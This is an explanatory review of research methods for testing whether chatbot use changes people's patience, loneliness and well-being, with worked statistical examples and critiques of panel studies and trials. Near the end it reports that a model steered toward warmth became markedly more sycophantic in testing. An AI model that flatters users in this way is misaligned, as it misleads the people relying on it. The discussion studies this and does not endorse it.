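4. How tired are you, from 1 to 7?

The first item records how often the day called for patience, so that the team does not conclude that someone has become more patient when their life has only become easier. The last item helps to separate tiredness from a lasting tendency. Random timing also matters, because prompts sent only after chatbot sessions would measure the mood a session leaves behind.

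If participants answer 75% of the prompts, the team would have about 74 reports per person, which is plenty, but the missing reports will not be a random selection. People ignore their phones when they are busy or in the middle of an argument, so the reports will include too few of these moments, which matter most. Impatient people may also find the prompts more annoying and answer fewer of them. The team can at least compare response rates between heavy and light users, and check whether people who missed many prompts scored differently on the starting questionnaire.

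Repeated questions about behaviour can change the people who answer them, an effect called reactivity. A man prompted seven times a day to report how calmly he has behaved may start to behave more calmly, or judge himself more strictly. To measure this, the team could randomly assign some participants to one prompt a day and others to seven, then compare partners' ratings of the two groups. Questions about chatbots may also make people use them less. The team can check for this in the donated histories by comparing each person's logged use during the fortnight with their use in the month before.

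### Separating bad days from lasting differences

The data now contain two kinds of comparison. Heavy users differ from light users, and each person's heavy days differ from their own light days. A multilevel model, which treats the reports as grouped within people, estimates the two separately:

$$y_{it} = \gamma + \beta_B\,\bar{x}_i + \beta_W\,(x_{it} - \bar{x}_i) + u_i + e_{it}$$

Here *y* is person *i*'s patience at prompt *t*, *x* is their hours of chatbot use that day, and x̄ is their average daily use. β<sub>B</sub> is the difference in patience between people whose average use differs by an hour, and β<sub>W</sub> is the change in one person's patience associated with an hour more use than is usual for them. The term *u* is whatever else makes this person lastingly more or less patient than others, and *e* is the remaining variation from moment to moment.

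The two slopes can have opposite signs. Suppose β<sub>B</sub> is +0.2 and β<sub>W</sub> is −0.1. People who use chatbots for an hour more than others are then 0.2 points more patient, but a given person is 0.1 points less patient on days when they use one for an hour more than usual. Perhaps retired people have both more time for chatbots and calmer lives, while a hectic day leads people both to ask a chatbot for help and to snap at their family. An analysis that ignored which observations came from the same person would mix the two slopes into a single number that describes neither the differences between people nor the changes within a person.

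A hectic day could both increase chatbot use and make people less patient, so a negative β<sub>W</sub> does not establish that chatbots cause impatience. Comparing morning use with afternoon patience establishes which came first, but pressure from a deadline can last all day and still produce the pattern. β<sub>W</sub> also describes day-to-day changes in states rather than changes in dispositions. It could be negative even if a person returned to the same usual level of patience every weekend for years.

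### How precisely 98 prompts measure a trait

The best estimate of someone's trait is roughly the average of their states. Suppose one person's ratings vary from moment to moment with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the 98 reports were independent, their average would have a standard error (typical error) of 1.2/√98, or about 0.12 points.

Reports close together in time are not independent, however. Someone who is irritable at noon is probably still rather irritable at two, so the second report partly repeats the first. Statisticians call the correlation between successive reports autocorrelation. If it is ρ, and fades steadily as reports get further apart, the number of independent reports that would be equally informative is about

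$$n_{\text{eff}} = n \times \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.3, the 98 reports are equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 0.17 points. The averages still distinguish people very well, with a reliability of about 0.96 if people's usual levels have a standard deviation of 0.8.

The multilevel model pulls each participant's estimate towards the average for all participants, and pulls it further when the participant has answered few prompts. If we ignore autocorrelation, the estimate would move about 18% of the way for someone with ten answers and about 2% for someone who answered all 98 prompts. This prevents a few bad moments from making someone look extremely impatient.

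To detect a change, the team repeats the two weeks of recording two years later. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.165, or 0.23 points, so one person's average must move by about 0.46 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. That is a little over half a standard deviation. With a questionnaire that has a reliability of 0.80, the change would have to be 1.24 standard deviations.

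This calculation assumes that each fortnight was typical. An ill child or an upcoming exam affects every report a person makes in a bad fortnight. If a person's level varies between fortnights with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the threshold doubles to about 0.95. Sending more prompts in the same fortnight would barely reduce it, but sampling four fortnights spread over each year would bring it back to about 0.47. A team studying lasting change on a limited budget should therefore spread its prompts over more periods and send fewer in each.

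Precision also falls when the team looks only at the relevant situations. If someone made the participant wait or repeat something before 20 of the 98 prompts, the average for those 20 has a standard error of at least 0.27 points. That is too imprecise to detect most changes in individuals, but still useful for comparing groups of several hundred people.

### Sampling chatbot users' days

In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) questioned 102 users of role-play companions, which are chatbots that act as a fictional character, over 14 days. For the first week, participants chatted daily on a platform the researchers had built. They chose an emoji for their mood when they first logged in each day, after five minutes of chatting and after another five. They then went a week without using the platform. On days 0, 7 and 14, they completed the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression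 in the past two weeks.

Mood tended to rise within each day's session. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Depression scores fell over the first week in the two groups that were most distressed overall at the start. In one of these groups, which had ten members, scores rose again during the week without the companion, which the researchers interpret as a rebound.

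That interpretation is open to doubt. Every participant used the companion and then stopped, so there was no control group to show how scores would have changed otherwise. The fall in the first week may be regression to the mean. The study also reports inconsistent statistics for the rebound, giving *Z* = 1.05 with *p* = 0.040, when a *Z* of that size normally corresponds to a *p* of about 0.29.

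The mood reports are unusually complete, with exactly 21 from each of the 102 people. But participants gave them inside the chat, during a session they had agreed to hold, so they are weak evidence of how many people would answer prompts at random moments. Although the study followed people for two weeks, its daily measurements cover only their states during chatbot use, not the other 23 hours of the day.

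Studies of general-purpose chatbots have sampled people in much the same way. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, which Phang and colleagues also describe, participants rated their emotions after each day's required ChatGPT session. A 2026 deactivation trial, which assigned users to stop using AI for a time, also sampled participants daily. To track patience or empathy, a study would have to send prompts whether or not participants had opened a chatbot, and ask how they behaved towards other people.

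### Inferring traits from chat text

Donated histories contain millions of words that people wrote without a researcher observing them, but attempts to measure the writers' traits from this text have had discouraging results so far. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, compared the conversations of 766 donors with their PHQ-8 depression scores. People with at least moderate symptoms used "I" and similar words more often (*d* = 0.29) and held more of their conversations late at night (*d* = 0.36). But the best model for identifying these people from their language reached an AUROC of 0.591, which means it would correctly rank a person with such symptoms above a person without them about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

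Timing may be part of the problem, since the questionnaire covered two weeks and the histories went back much further. Depression scores reflect recent symptoms, while a lasting trait might show up more consistently across the histories. No comparable result for patience or empathy supports this yet.

The chatbot also influences what people write. In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students to learn mindfulness for 30 days from a general chatbot, a chatbot that guided them through structured exercises, or a website. Students' language became much more positive with the structured chatbot than with the general one (*d* = 0.99), but changes in self-reported mood did not differ significantly between the groups. Only 42 students finished the trial, so it could have missed a real difference in mood. Still, an exercise that asks people to describe things calmly will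 produce calm descriptions regardless of how they feel.

Comparing a user's messages over several years raises a problem of measurement invariance, because the same kind of message may not reflect the same disposition throughout. Suppose a woman's messages grow steadily shorter and blunter between 2023 and 2026. She may have become less patient, or she may have learned that the chatbot understands fragments, begun dictating on her phone, or turned on a memory feature that leaves her less to explain. A blunt message in 2026 therefore indicates less about her temper than the same message would have in 2023.

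Even without such changes, how politely people treat a chatbot is weak evidence of how politely they treat other people. In InVivoGPT, only about 4% of users' messages contained politeness markers such as "please", but this doesn't show that the donors are equally impolite to people. Chat text is better evidence of users' relationship with the chatbot. Phang and colleagues, for example, found more affectionate language among users who said they considered ChatGPT a friend.

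To test whether text can measure patience with people, researchers would need messages that participants wrote to other people and ratings from the recipients. A study could ask volunteers to donate their chatbot history and some of their ordinary messages, then test whether a change in one predicts a change in the other. It would have to identify the messages that a chatbot had drafted, because these might become kinder over the years while their senders stayed the same.

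## Panel studies and the rival explanations of a change

A panel study questions the same people several times without intervening. Suppose the heavy chatbot users in such a study become less patient over two years, and both the patience scores and the records of use are accurate. Chatbots may still not be the cause. Impatient people may have chosen to use chatbots more, or losing a job may have given someone more time for chatbots and made them less patient. Everyone is also two years older and lives in a society that has changed. Statistical models can address some of these explanations, but no model addresses all of them.

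### Why users and non-users differ

Selection means that people who take something up already differ from those who don't. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults. Half score 3 on a patience questionnaire, half score 4, and nobody's score ever changes. Chatbots appeal more to impatient people, so 300 of the low scorers use one daily, compared with 100 of the high scorers.

| | Daily users | Everyone else |
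|---|---|---|
| People who score 3 | 300 | 200 |
| People who score 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Average score | 3.25 | 3.67 |

Users in this town score 0.42 points lower, although chatbots have affected nobody. A single survey can't distinguish this town from one where chatbots caused the gap. A panel study can help. The gap here stays the same each year, but it should widen if continued use were making people less patient. However, a constant gap doesn't rule out an earlier effect. If chatbots made people less patient in their first few months of use and then had no further effect, a panel that began after those months would also find a constant gap.

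In reverse causation, a change in the person leads to a change in use. A woman who sleeps badly for a year may lose patience with tedious emails and start giving them to a chatbot. Influence can also run both ways. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few social contacts turn to AI companions, see even less of other people and become lonelier.

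A common cause affects both use and the disposition. A man who loses his job may write his applications with a chatbot and also snap at his children. His use goes up and his patience goes down, but neither change causes the other. Comparing him with his past self does not solve this problem, because the job loss changed both.

Whole societies also change over time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports an analysis by Valeria Pfeifer and a colleague of audio recordings from over 2,000 people. Between 2005 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed, the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year, a total decline of 28%. If the decline has continued, researchers who recorded only chatbot users in 2023 and 2026 would find them speaking less, and might wrongly blame chatbots.

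Comparing users with non-users removes such drift if it affects both groups equally. That is doubtful if most users are in their twenties and most non-users in their sixties, because the two age groups may change at different rates. Researchers can compare people of the same age, but as chatbots spread, the remaining non-users may become increasingly unusual.

### The cross-lagged panel model

Psychologists who want to know which of two things influences the other have mostly used the cross-lagged panel model. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, cites a review of 270 articles in which it made up more than 90% of the models used for this purpose. If *y* is patience and *x* is chatbot use, the model for person *i* at survey *t* is

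$$y_{it} = \alpha_y + \beta_y\,y_{i,t-1} + \gamma_y\,x_{i,t-1} + d_{yit}$$

$$x_{it} = \alpha_x + \beta_x\,x_{i,t-1} + \gamma_x\,y_{i,t-1} + d_{xit}$$

Each α is a constant, each β describes how far a score carries over from the previous survey (or "wave"), and each *d* is the part of the score that the rest of the equation doesn't explain. The cross-lagged coefficient γ<sub>y</sub> is the expected difference in patience now, for each unit of difference in chatbot use at the last wave, between people who were equally patient at that wave. γ<sub>x</sub> is the corresponding coefficient for the influence of patience on later use. A negative γ<sub>y</sub> and a γ<sub>x</sub> of zero would seem to show that chatbots reduce patience and that impatience does not increase use.

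Unfortunately, selection alone can produce a negative γ<sub>y</sub>. With standardised scores and two waves,

$$\gamma_y = \frac{r_{x_1y_2} - r_{x_1y_1}\,r_{y_1y_2}}{1 - r_{x_1y_1}^2}$$

where each *r* is the correlation between the two scores named beneath it. Suppose use and patience correlate at −0.30 only because impatient people like chatbots. Nobody's usual level is changing, so use at the first wave also correlates at −0.30 with patience at the second. Patience correlates with itself at 0.60 across the two waves, because people's moods differ and the questionnaire contains error. Then γ<sub>y</sub> is (−0.30 + 0.18)/0.91, or −0.13, even though chatbots have no effect.

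Regression to the mean causes the false effect, since heavy and light users who had equal scores at one wave move back towards their different usual levels by the next. The effect is not small by the field's standards. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (Marttila, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) cites a proposal to count cross-lagged effects of 0.03 as small, 0.07 as medium and 0.12 as large.

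*The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* tested the cross-lagged panel model on randomly chosen pairs of variables with correlations between 0.20 and 0.70 from a large longitudinal study. It found significant effects in 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in published research. Some of these variables may influence each other, but surely not nearly all of them. Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, showed with simulated data that the model is very likely to find effects that don't exist and can underestimate effects that do.

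### Separating usual levels from departures

Usami credits the most popular remedy to a 2015 paper by Ellen Hamaker and two colleagues. Their random-intercept cross-lagged panel model first splits each score into three parts:

$$x_{it} = \mu_{xt} + I_{xi} + x^*_{it}, \qquad y_{it} = \mu_{yt} + I_{yi} + y^*_{it}$$

Here μ is the average of the whole sample at that wave, *I* is the person's lasting distance from the average (the "random intercept"), and the starred term is their departure from their own usual level. The model then looks for cross-lagged effects only among the departures:

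$$y^*_{it} = \beta_y\,y^*_{i,t-1} + \gamma_y\,x^*_{i,t-1} + d^*_{yit}$$

$$x^*_{it} = \beta_x\,x^*_{i,t-1} + \gamma_x\,y^*_{i,t-1} + d^*_{xit}$$

Suppose the sample's average patience is 3.5 at every wave and a woman usually scores 0.3 above it, at 3.8. At one wave she scores 3.7 and uses chatbots for an hour a day more than she usually does. If β<sub>y</sub> is 0.2 and γ<sub>y</sub> is −0.05, the model predicts that her score at the next wave will differ from her usual level by 0.2 × (−0.1) − 0.05 × 1 = −0.07 points, which puts it at 3.73.

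This removes the effect of stable selection. In the example that produced a false γ<sub>y</sub> of −0.13, departures in use were unrelated to departures in patience, so the new model would give a γ<sub>y</sub> of about zero. The averages μ also absorb any ageing or social change that affects everyone equally. But the model needs at least three waves of data. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* cites a warning that results from small samples are unstable with fewer than four waves.

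The random intercept poses a particular problem for research on dispositions, because the model assumes that people's usual levels, relative to the rest of the sample, stay the same throughout the study. Suppose heavy chatbot use made a man less patient in 2023 and he has stayed that way. In a panel that begins in 2025, his low patience and heavy use both go into his intercepts, so the estimated effects leave out the lasting change that researchers want to find. In *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, Hamaker (2023) reports that defenders of the older model make a similar argument, that many psychological theories concern long-lasting differences between people and the newer models don't let these differences contribute to the estimated effects.

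The defenders are right that the newer models discard this information, but the older model cannot distinguish lasting effects from selection. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, a reply to Lucas, offers another defence, arguing that researchers can often deal with selection by measuring the relevant differences between people and adjusting for them. In studies of chatbot use, these might include income, health, working hours and patience in childhood. The approach is reasonable if researchers measure every difference that matters, but they cannot confirm from the data that they have.

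### Causes that change over time

A random intercept accounts only for causes that stay constant. *These are not the effects you are looking for* (Rohrer and Murayama, 2023) gives the example of a temporary cause, a party that makes someone talkative that evening and happier over the next few days. Talkativeness will then predict the next day's happiness even if talking has no effect on it. Adjusting for happiness that evening doesn't solve this, because much of the extra happiness comes later. Similarly, if losing a job increases chatbot use within a week but reduces patience over several months, use will predict a later loss of patience without causing it.

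Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models*, used 960 simulations to test how much this matters. Each simulated 10,000 people measured three times on two variables that never influenced each other. Both variables depended on stable traits and on a shared temporary state, which could stand for bullying or poor health. Whenever this state affected both variables and carried over from one wave to the next, the random-intercept model produced false effects between them. These were largest when the state was persistent and both it and the stable traits strongly influenced the variables.

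Sorjonen and colleagues then reanalysed data on 1,856 Dutch teenagers from a study that had used the random-intercept model to conclude that higher self-esteem led to less emotional eating. They found the same effect (β = −0.12), but it failed a time-reversed check. If self-esteem reduces emotional eating, then among teenagers who end up with the same level of emotional eating, those with higher self-esteem at the start should have begun with more of it, but they had begun with less. This casts doubt on the original conclusion but doesn't refute it, because a small real effect could fail the same check if low self-esteem and emotional eating already tended to occur together at each wave.

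Rohrer and Murayama still consider repeated measurements very helpful, because they can rule out many stable causes that nobody thought to measure. They also point out that within-person data can miss effects that take longer than the study to develop. A one-year panel that finds no effect on patience is therefore weak evidence against a slow change over ten years.

### Loneliness over twelve months

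Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the past four months, such as for company, regular conversation or advice on life decisions. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people took part, and between 26% and 30% reported some social use in each wave.

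The study measured loneliness both with a single question about emotional isolation and with a broader measure of social connection. The results differed:

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did more chatbot use predict loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | Not significantly |

Both measures suggest that lonely people turn to chatbots, which would produce a correlation between use and loneliness even if chatbots did no harm. Only the single question suggests that chatbots make people lonelier. Dunn, quoted by the Association for Psychological Science, explains the difference by describing social connection as part of a more stable self-image, which she would not expect chatbots to reshape. If she is right, the study found a change in people's recent feelings of isolation,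 but not in the measure that most resembles a trait.

The two results may also differ by chance. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.05 on one measure and 0.03 on the other, each with a standard error of 0.02. The first is statistically significant and the second is not, but a difference that small could easily arise by chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. A single question also makes it hard to detect a response shift, in which people start to judge isolation by a different standard.

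Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, which can be common causes. Breakups tended to precede a fall in social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the link between the two. But a list of events can miss gradual changes. Someone whose mood worsens slowly over a winter may use chatbots more and feel more isolated without having any event to report.

Hedrih reports that 979 participants completed all four surveys and 466 completed three, so about a third completed only one or two. If the people who became loneliest stopped answering, the study could have underestimated how much loneliness grew.

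### Character.AI users a year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how readily they confided in them. The well-being score averaged six ratings, including life satisfaction and loneliness.

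Use at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later, once the model accounted for initial well-being and for use at follow-up. For intensity of use, β was −0.03 (*p* = 0.51). But the researchers did find an indirect link, which they calculated as

$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b$$

where *a* is the link from use at the start to use at follow-up, and *b* is the link from use at follow-up to well-being at follow-up. For intensity this came to −0.03 (*p* = 0.025), and for companionship and confiding to −0.02.

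Only *a* connects the two surveys. *b* relates use to well-being reported in the same survey, so it does not show which changed first. Suppose chatbot use made one user unhappy in the third month, while another user became unhappy for other reasons in the tenth month and then turned to a chatbot. At follow-up, both would be heavy users with low well-being, and both would make *b* more negative.

The researchers tried to address this by replacing use at follow-up with simulated use between the surveys, calculated as a weighted average of the two reports plus varying amounts of random noise. The association between use and well-being remained negative but weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. This is consistent with a harmful effect that acts quickly, but equally consistent with unhappy people turning to chatbots shortly before the second survey. The simulated values can't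 show which came first because they are based on the same two reports.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed that chatbots lower well-being by replacing human company. People who used chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the researchers asked about time with other people only at follow-up, so all three measurements came from the same survey. The same pattern would appear if people moved to a new city, saw fewer friends and then downloaded Character.AI. The study's two waves are also too few for a random-intercept model.

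Most of the 743 people who did not return could not be contacted, because about 60% of the original sample were no longer active on Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them. More than 90% of the roughly 480 people the researchers could still contact took part. This is less worrying than if hundreds had refused, but those who left Prolific may still differ from those who stayed.

The people who returned differed at the start from those who did not. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation higher in intensity of use, and about 27% lower for each standard deviation higher in well-being. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second. Because happier people were less likely to return, this drop would overstate any real decline, and it could have appeared even if nobody's satisfaction had changed.

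The models adjust for use and well-being at the start, which limits the bias from dropout that depends on those scores alone. Dropout that depends on later events is a more serious problem. Suppose that during the year well-being improves for 50 of 100 heavy users and declines for the other 50. Many of those who improve find work that pays better than surveys, so only 15 of them return for the follow-up, compared with 25 of those who decline. If light users are equally likely to return whether they improve or decline, heavy use will look harmful even when it has no effect.

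Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout with a Heckman model, which estimated people's chances of returning partly from how many tasks they had previously completed on Prolific. The correction is most convincing if that number affects who returns but is otherwise unrelated to later well-being. The two may be related in other ways, however, since people who do many paid surveys may be short of money or work.

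The safest conclusion is that intensive users tended to remain intensive users, and that people who were using companions heavily at the second survey were somewhat less happy at that time. The study does not establish whether the companions made them less happy. It also measured well-being, which can fall because of a bad year without any change in disposition.

### Links within a wave but not between waves

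A study of Finnish adults illustrates how much the interval between surveys matters. Marttila and colleagues surveyed 753 people every six months from 2021 to 2023 about loneliness and problematic internet use, meaning poorly controlled use that causes distress. The study was not about chatbots, but it had six waves, twice the minimum for a random-intercept model.

The researchers used a dynamic panel model, which can be written as

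$$y_{it} = \rho\,y_{i,t-1} + b_0\,x_{it} + b_1\,x_{i,t-1} + a_i + e_{it}$$

Here *y* is loneliness and *x* is problematic use. The term *a*<sub>i</sub> covers stable differences between people, *b*<sub>0</sub> is the link between *x* and *y* in the same wave, and *b*<sub>1</sub> is the link between *x* in the previous wave and *y* in the current one. In a second model, *y* is problematic use and *x* is loneliness.

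| Link examined | Same wave (β) | Six months earlier (β) |
|---|---|---|
| From problematic use to loneliness | 0.121 | −0.037 (not significant) |
| From loneliness to problematic use | 0.185 | 0.038 (not significant) |

Links from twelve months earlier were not significant either. People were lonelier than usual when their internet use was more problematic than usual, but neither predicted a later change in the other.

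One explanation is that the influence works faster than the surveys could record. Marttila and colleagues imagine someone who starts using the internet heavily four months after the first survey and feels lonelier by the fifth month. Both scores are high at the six-month survey, so the changes look simultaneous even though the heavy use came first. They also borrow an example about aspirin, which does nothing within minutes, helps a great deal after a few hours and has little effect the next day. Researchers who checked only the next day would conclude that aspirin doesn't work.

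The same-wave links also don't show which way the influence runs. Statistical Horizons' *Getting the Lags Right* asks how a researcher who lets *x* affect *y* at the same moment can know that the estimate isn't really the effect of *y* on *x*. Models of this family have some support. In simulations, *How to Deal With Reverse Causality Using Panel Data?* (Leszczensky and Wolbring, 2022) found that a cross-lagged model that removes stable differences protects against bias from reverse causation in a wide range of conditions. But such a model cannot remove every common cause. Marttila and colleagues found that the links held after adjusting for stress and mental health, but acknowledge that job loss, divorce or illness could increase both loneliness and problematic use.

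If the same-wave link is causal, the model also predicts what would happen if someone's problematic use stayed high. In the simplest version of the model, *b*<sub>0</sub> was 0.138 and ρ was 0.047, so the long-run effect is

$$\frac{b_0}{1-\rho} = \frac{0.138}{1-0.047} \approx 0.145$$

Someone whose problematic use stayed one standard deviation above their usual level would become about 0.145 standard deviations lonelier, almost entirely within the first wave, and stay that way. If a panel study of chatbot users showed the same pattern for patience, it would suggest that patience depends on current use and would largely recover if use fell. A lasting change in disposition should still be visible at later waves, even after use fell.

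Researchers could look for both kinds of change by surveying people every week for a month and repeating this every year. The weekly surveys would help show what comes first, and the yearly repetition would show whether the change lasts.

### Bans and outages

In a natural experiment, an event that people did not choose changes their exposure. ChatGPT, for example, was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. The loss of access was unrelated to how lonely or patient individual Italians were, so a researcher could compare the change in their patience with the change in France over the same weeks.

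Suppose average patience rose by 0.01 points more in Italy than in France, and the ban made 10% of Italians stop using chatbots. If the ban affected patience only by making people stop, the effect on those who stopped was

$$\frac{0.01}{0.10} = 0.1 \text{ points}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference between countries, a study would need about 22,600 people in each, assuming a standard deviation of 0.6 points and a correlation of 0.80 between the two tests. It would also need patience scores from before the ban, which nobody can collect afterwards. People who reached ChatGPT through a foreign connection or switched to another chatbot would shrink the difference further. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so the Italian ban could not show what happens when people stop after years of use.

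Outages are less useful for studying dispositions because they usually last only hours. A team that already sends people daily prompts could compare participants' patience during an outage with their patience at the same hour on other days. But an outage is itself annoying, especially just before a deadline. Someone who snaps at a colleague while the chatbot is down may be reacting to the interruption, and would probably do the same if their email stopped working.

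A permanent age limit would change exposure for longer. If a company barred everyone under 18, researchers could compare people a few months under 18 with people a few months over, who should otherwise be very similar. But the comparison would cover only a short period, because the younger group would soon turn 18. Some of them would also lie about their age or use another service.

### Matched comparisons of social-media posts

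When no outside event separates users from non-users, researchers can compare users with non-users who resemble them. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, did this with Reddit posts. They identified users of the companion chatbot Replika by looking for people who wrote about "my Replika", and treated each person's first post in a Replika forum as the start of use. They compared these people with others who posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, in forums about voice assistants, or in neither.

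To match the groups, the researchers estimated a propensity score for each person, meaning the probability of being a Replika user given their earlier posts and activity. They then compared people with similar scores. After matching, 1,984 Replika users remained. For each outcome, the researchers calculated a difference in differences:

$$(R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

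where *R* is the Replika group, *C* is a comparison group, and each period lasts a year. If the share of lonely posts rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% in a comparison group, the estimate would be 0.6 percentage points.

According to a classifier trained on posts from a loneliness forum, the share of posts expressing loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups. Language suggesting suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points more. Replika users' writing also focused more on other people, which the researchers regard as a favourable sign.

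Subtracting the "before" scores removes stable differences between the groups, and subtracting the comparison group's change removes trends that affect everyone. But the method assumes that without Replika, both groups would have changed by the same amount. The researchers checked whether the groups had been following similar trends beforehand, but that check can't detect an event that happens just as people start using Replika. For example, a man whose wife dies may download Replika that month and write lonelier posts for the next year, even though his earlier posts would match those of a man whose wife is still alive.

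The date of the first forum post is also a poor measure of when use began. Someone may have talked to Replika for six months before posting about it, so they were already using it for half of their "before" year. Joining a Replika forum can also change what people write. Members discuss why they wanted a companion, so a new member may mention loneliness more often without feeling any lonelier.

Results can also depend on the comparison group. Replika users expressed about 20% less anxiety than matched people from the voice-assistant forums, but did not differ significantly from the other two groups. A study that used only the voice-assistant group for comparison might have concluded that AI companions reduce anxiety.

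### Panels that measure dispositions

None of the panels described above measured patience, empathy or careful reasoning. Folk and Dunn's measure of social connection comes closest to a stable trait, and it is the only one of their measures on which chatbot use had no significant effect. Carrillo and colleagues measured Need for Cognition repeatedly, but over only three weeks. The study of smartphone use and procrastination followed Chinese undergraduates through four waves in one academic year. Procrastination is closer to persistence than loneliness is, but the study did not cover chatbots.

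A panel started now has a serious disadvantage, because many participants will already have used chatbots for years. It may be better to add questions about chatbot use to an existing panel that has measured patience or empathy since before late 2022. Researchers could then check whether people who later became heavy users were already becoming less patient before they started using chatbots. If they were, a continued decline at the same rate would not be evidence that chatbots caused it. If the decline began only after they started using chatbots, and similar non-users showed none, selection and ageing would be much less likely explanations. Researchers would still have to consider what else changed in people's lives at that time.

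## Experiments that assign people to use a chatbot

In several trials, researchers have randomly assigned who uses a chatbot, or which chatbot each person uses. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the difference can't be due to selection, reverse causation or ageing.

Random assignment protects only the comparison between the assigned groups, however. When their treatments differ in several ways, the result doesn't show which difference mattered. In *Tailored to you*, one group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations and instructions on how to use them. On the first day there were no earlier conversations to summarize, yet its users were already less inclined to follow its advice than users of the ordinary version (*d* = −0.35). The researchers suspect that the extra instructions caused this.

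### One chatbot against another

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The assigned condition had no significant effect on these outcomes, but they were worse among people who chose to use the chatbot more.

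That last result is correlational, because participants chose how long to chat. A woman whose sister moves abroad in the second week might chat for longer and also end the month lonelier, whichever version she was assigned. To find out whether extra minutes do harm, researchers would have to assign five minutes to some people and thirty to others.

Similar care is needed with effects of repetition. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people completed a conversation of 15 to 20 minutes about their relationships on each of five consecutive days. One group's chatbot knew nothing about them, another's had the summaries of earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a questionnaire. Personalisation made no significant difference to how close people felt to the chatbot. Closeness rose in all three groups, by a *d* of 0.19 per session, and so did ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness.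 (These values of *d* are larger than the usual formula would give, because the study divided by the variation left over within people.)

The study attributes the rises to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but every participant in the analysis had five sessions, so the rise from Monday to Friday is a before-and-after comparison. The topic changed daily, and conversations would have seemed deeper by Friday if the later topics were more intimate. The analysis also left out people who quit, and those who were growing tired of the chatbot may have been the most likely to do so. A trial to test the effect of repetition would randomly assign people to one, three or five sessions and question them all on the same day.

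### Setting the dose

A trial with only two versions of a chatbot can miss an effect that rises and then falls as a trait such as friendliness increases. Suppose people rate a neutral chatbot at 60 out of 100, a friendly one at 66 and a gushing one at 61. Researchers who tested only the neutral and gushing versions would find a difference of one point and might conclude that friendliness hardly matters. A dose-response design avoids this by assigning people to chatbots with several levels of the same trait.

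*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the chatbot, which differed in how strongly they sought a relationship, for instance by joking, claiming feelings and experiences of their own, and showing a personal interest in the user. They also randomly assigned people to talk about either personal matters or UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier sessions.

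To set the dose, they used a method called a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms these in a series of layers. The researchers collected pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one distant, and trained a list of numbers *v* which, when added at one layer, made the first kind of reply more probable and the second kind less so. In the trial, they replaced the model's internal state *h* at that layer with

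$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

where λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At λ = 0 the model behaved as usual, and negative values made it colder and more formal.

Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can undo them by asking the chatbot to talk differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, the instructed models' style shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model's shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Participants therefore mostly got the level of warmth they were assigned. But steering the model to be warmer also raised its score on a test of sycophancy, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, so some of the apparent effect of friendliness may be an effect of flattery.

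After each session, people rated how engaging the chatbot was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) scored about 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than they had at first and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging.

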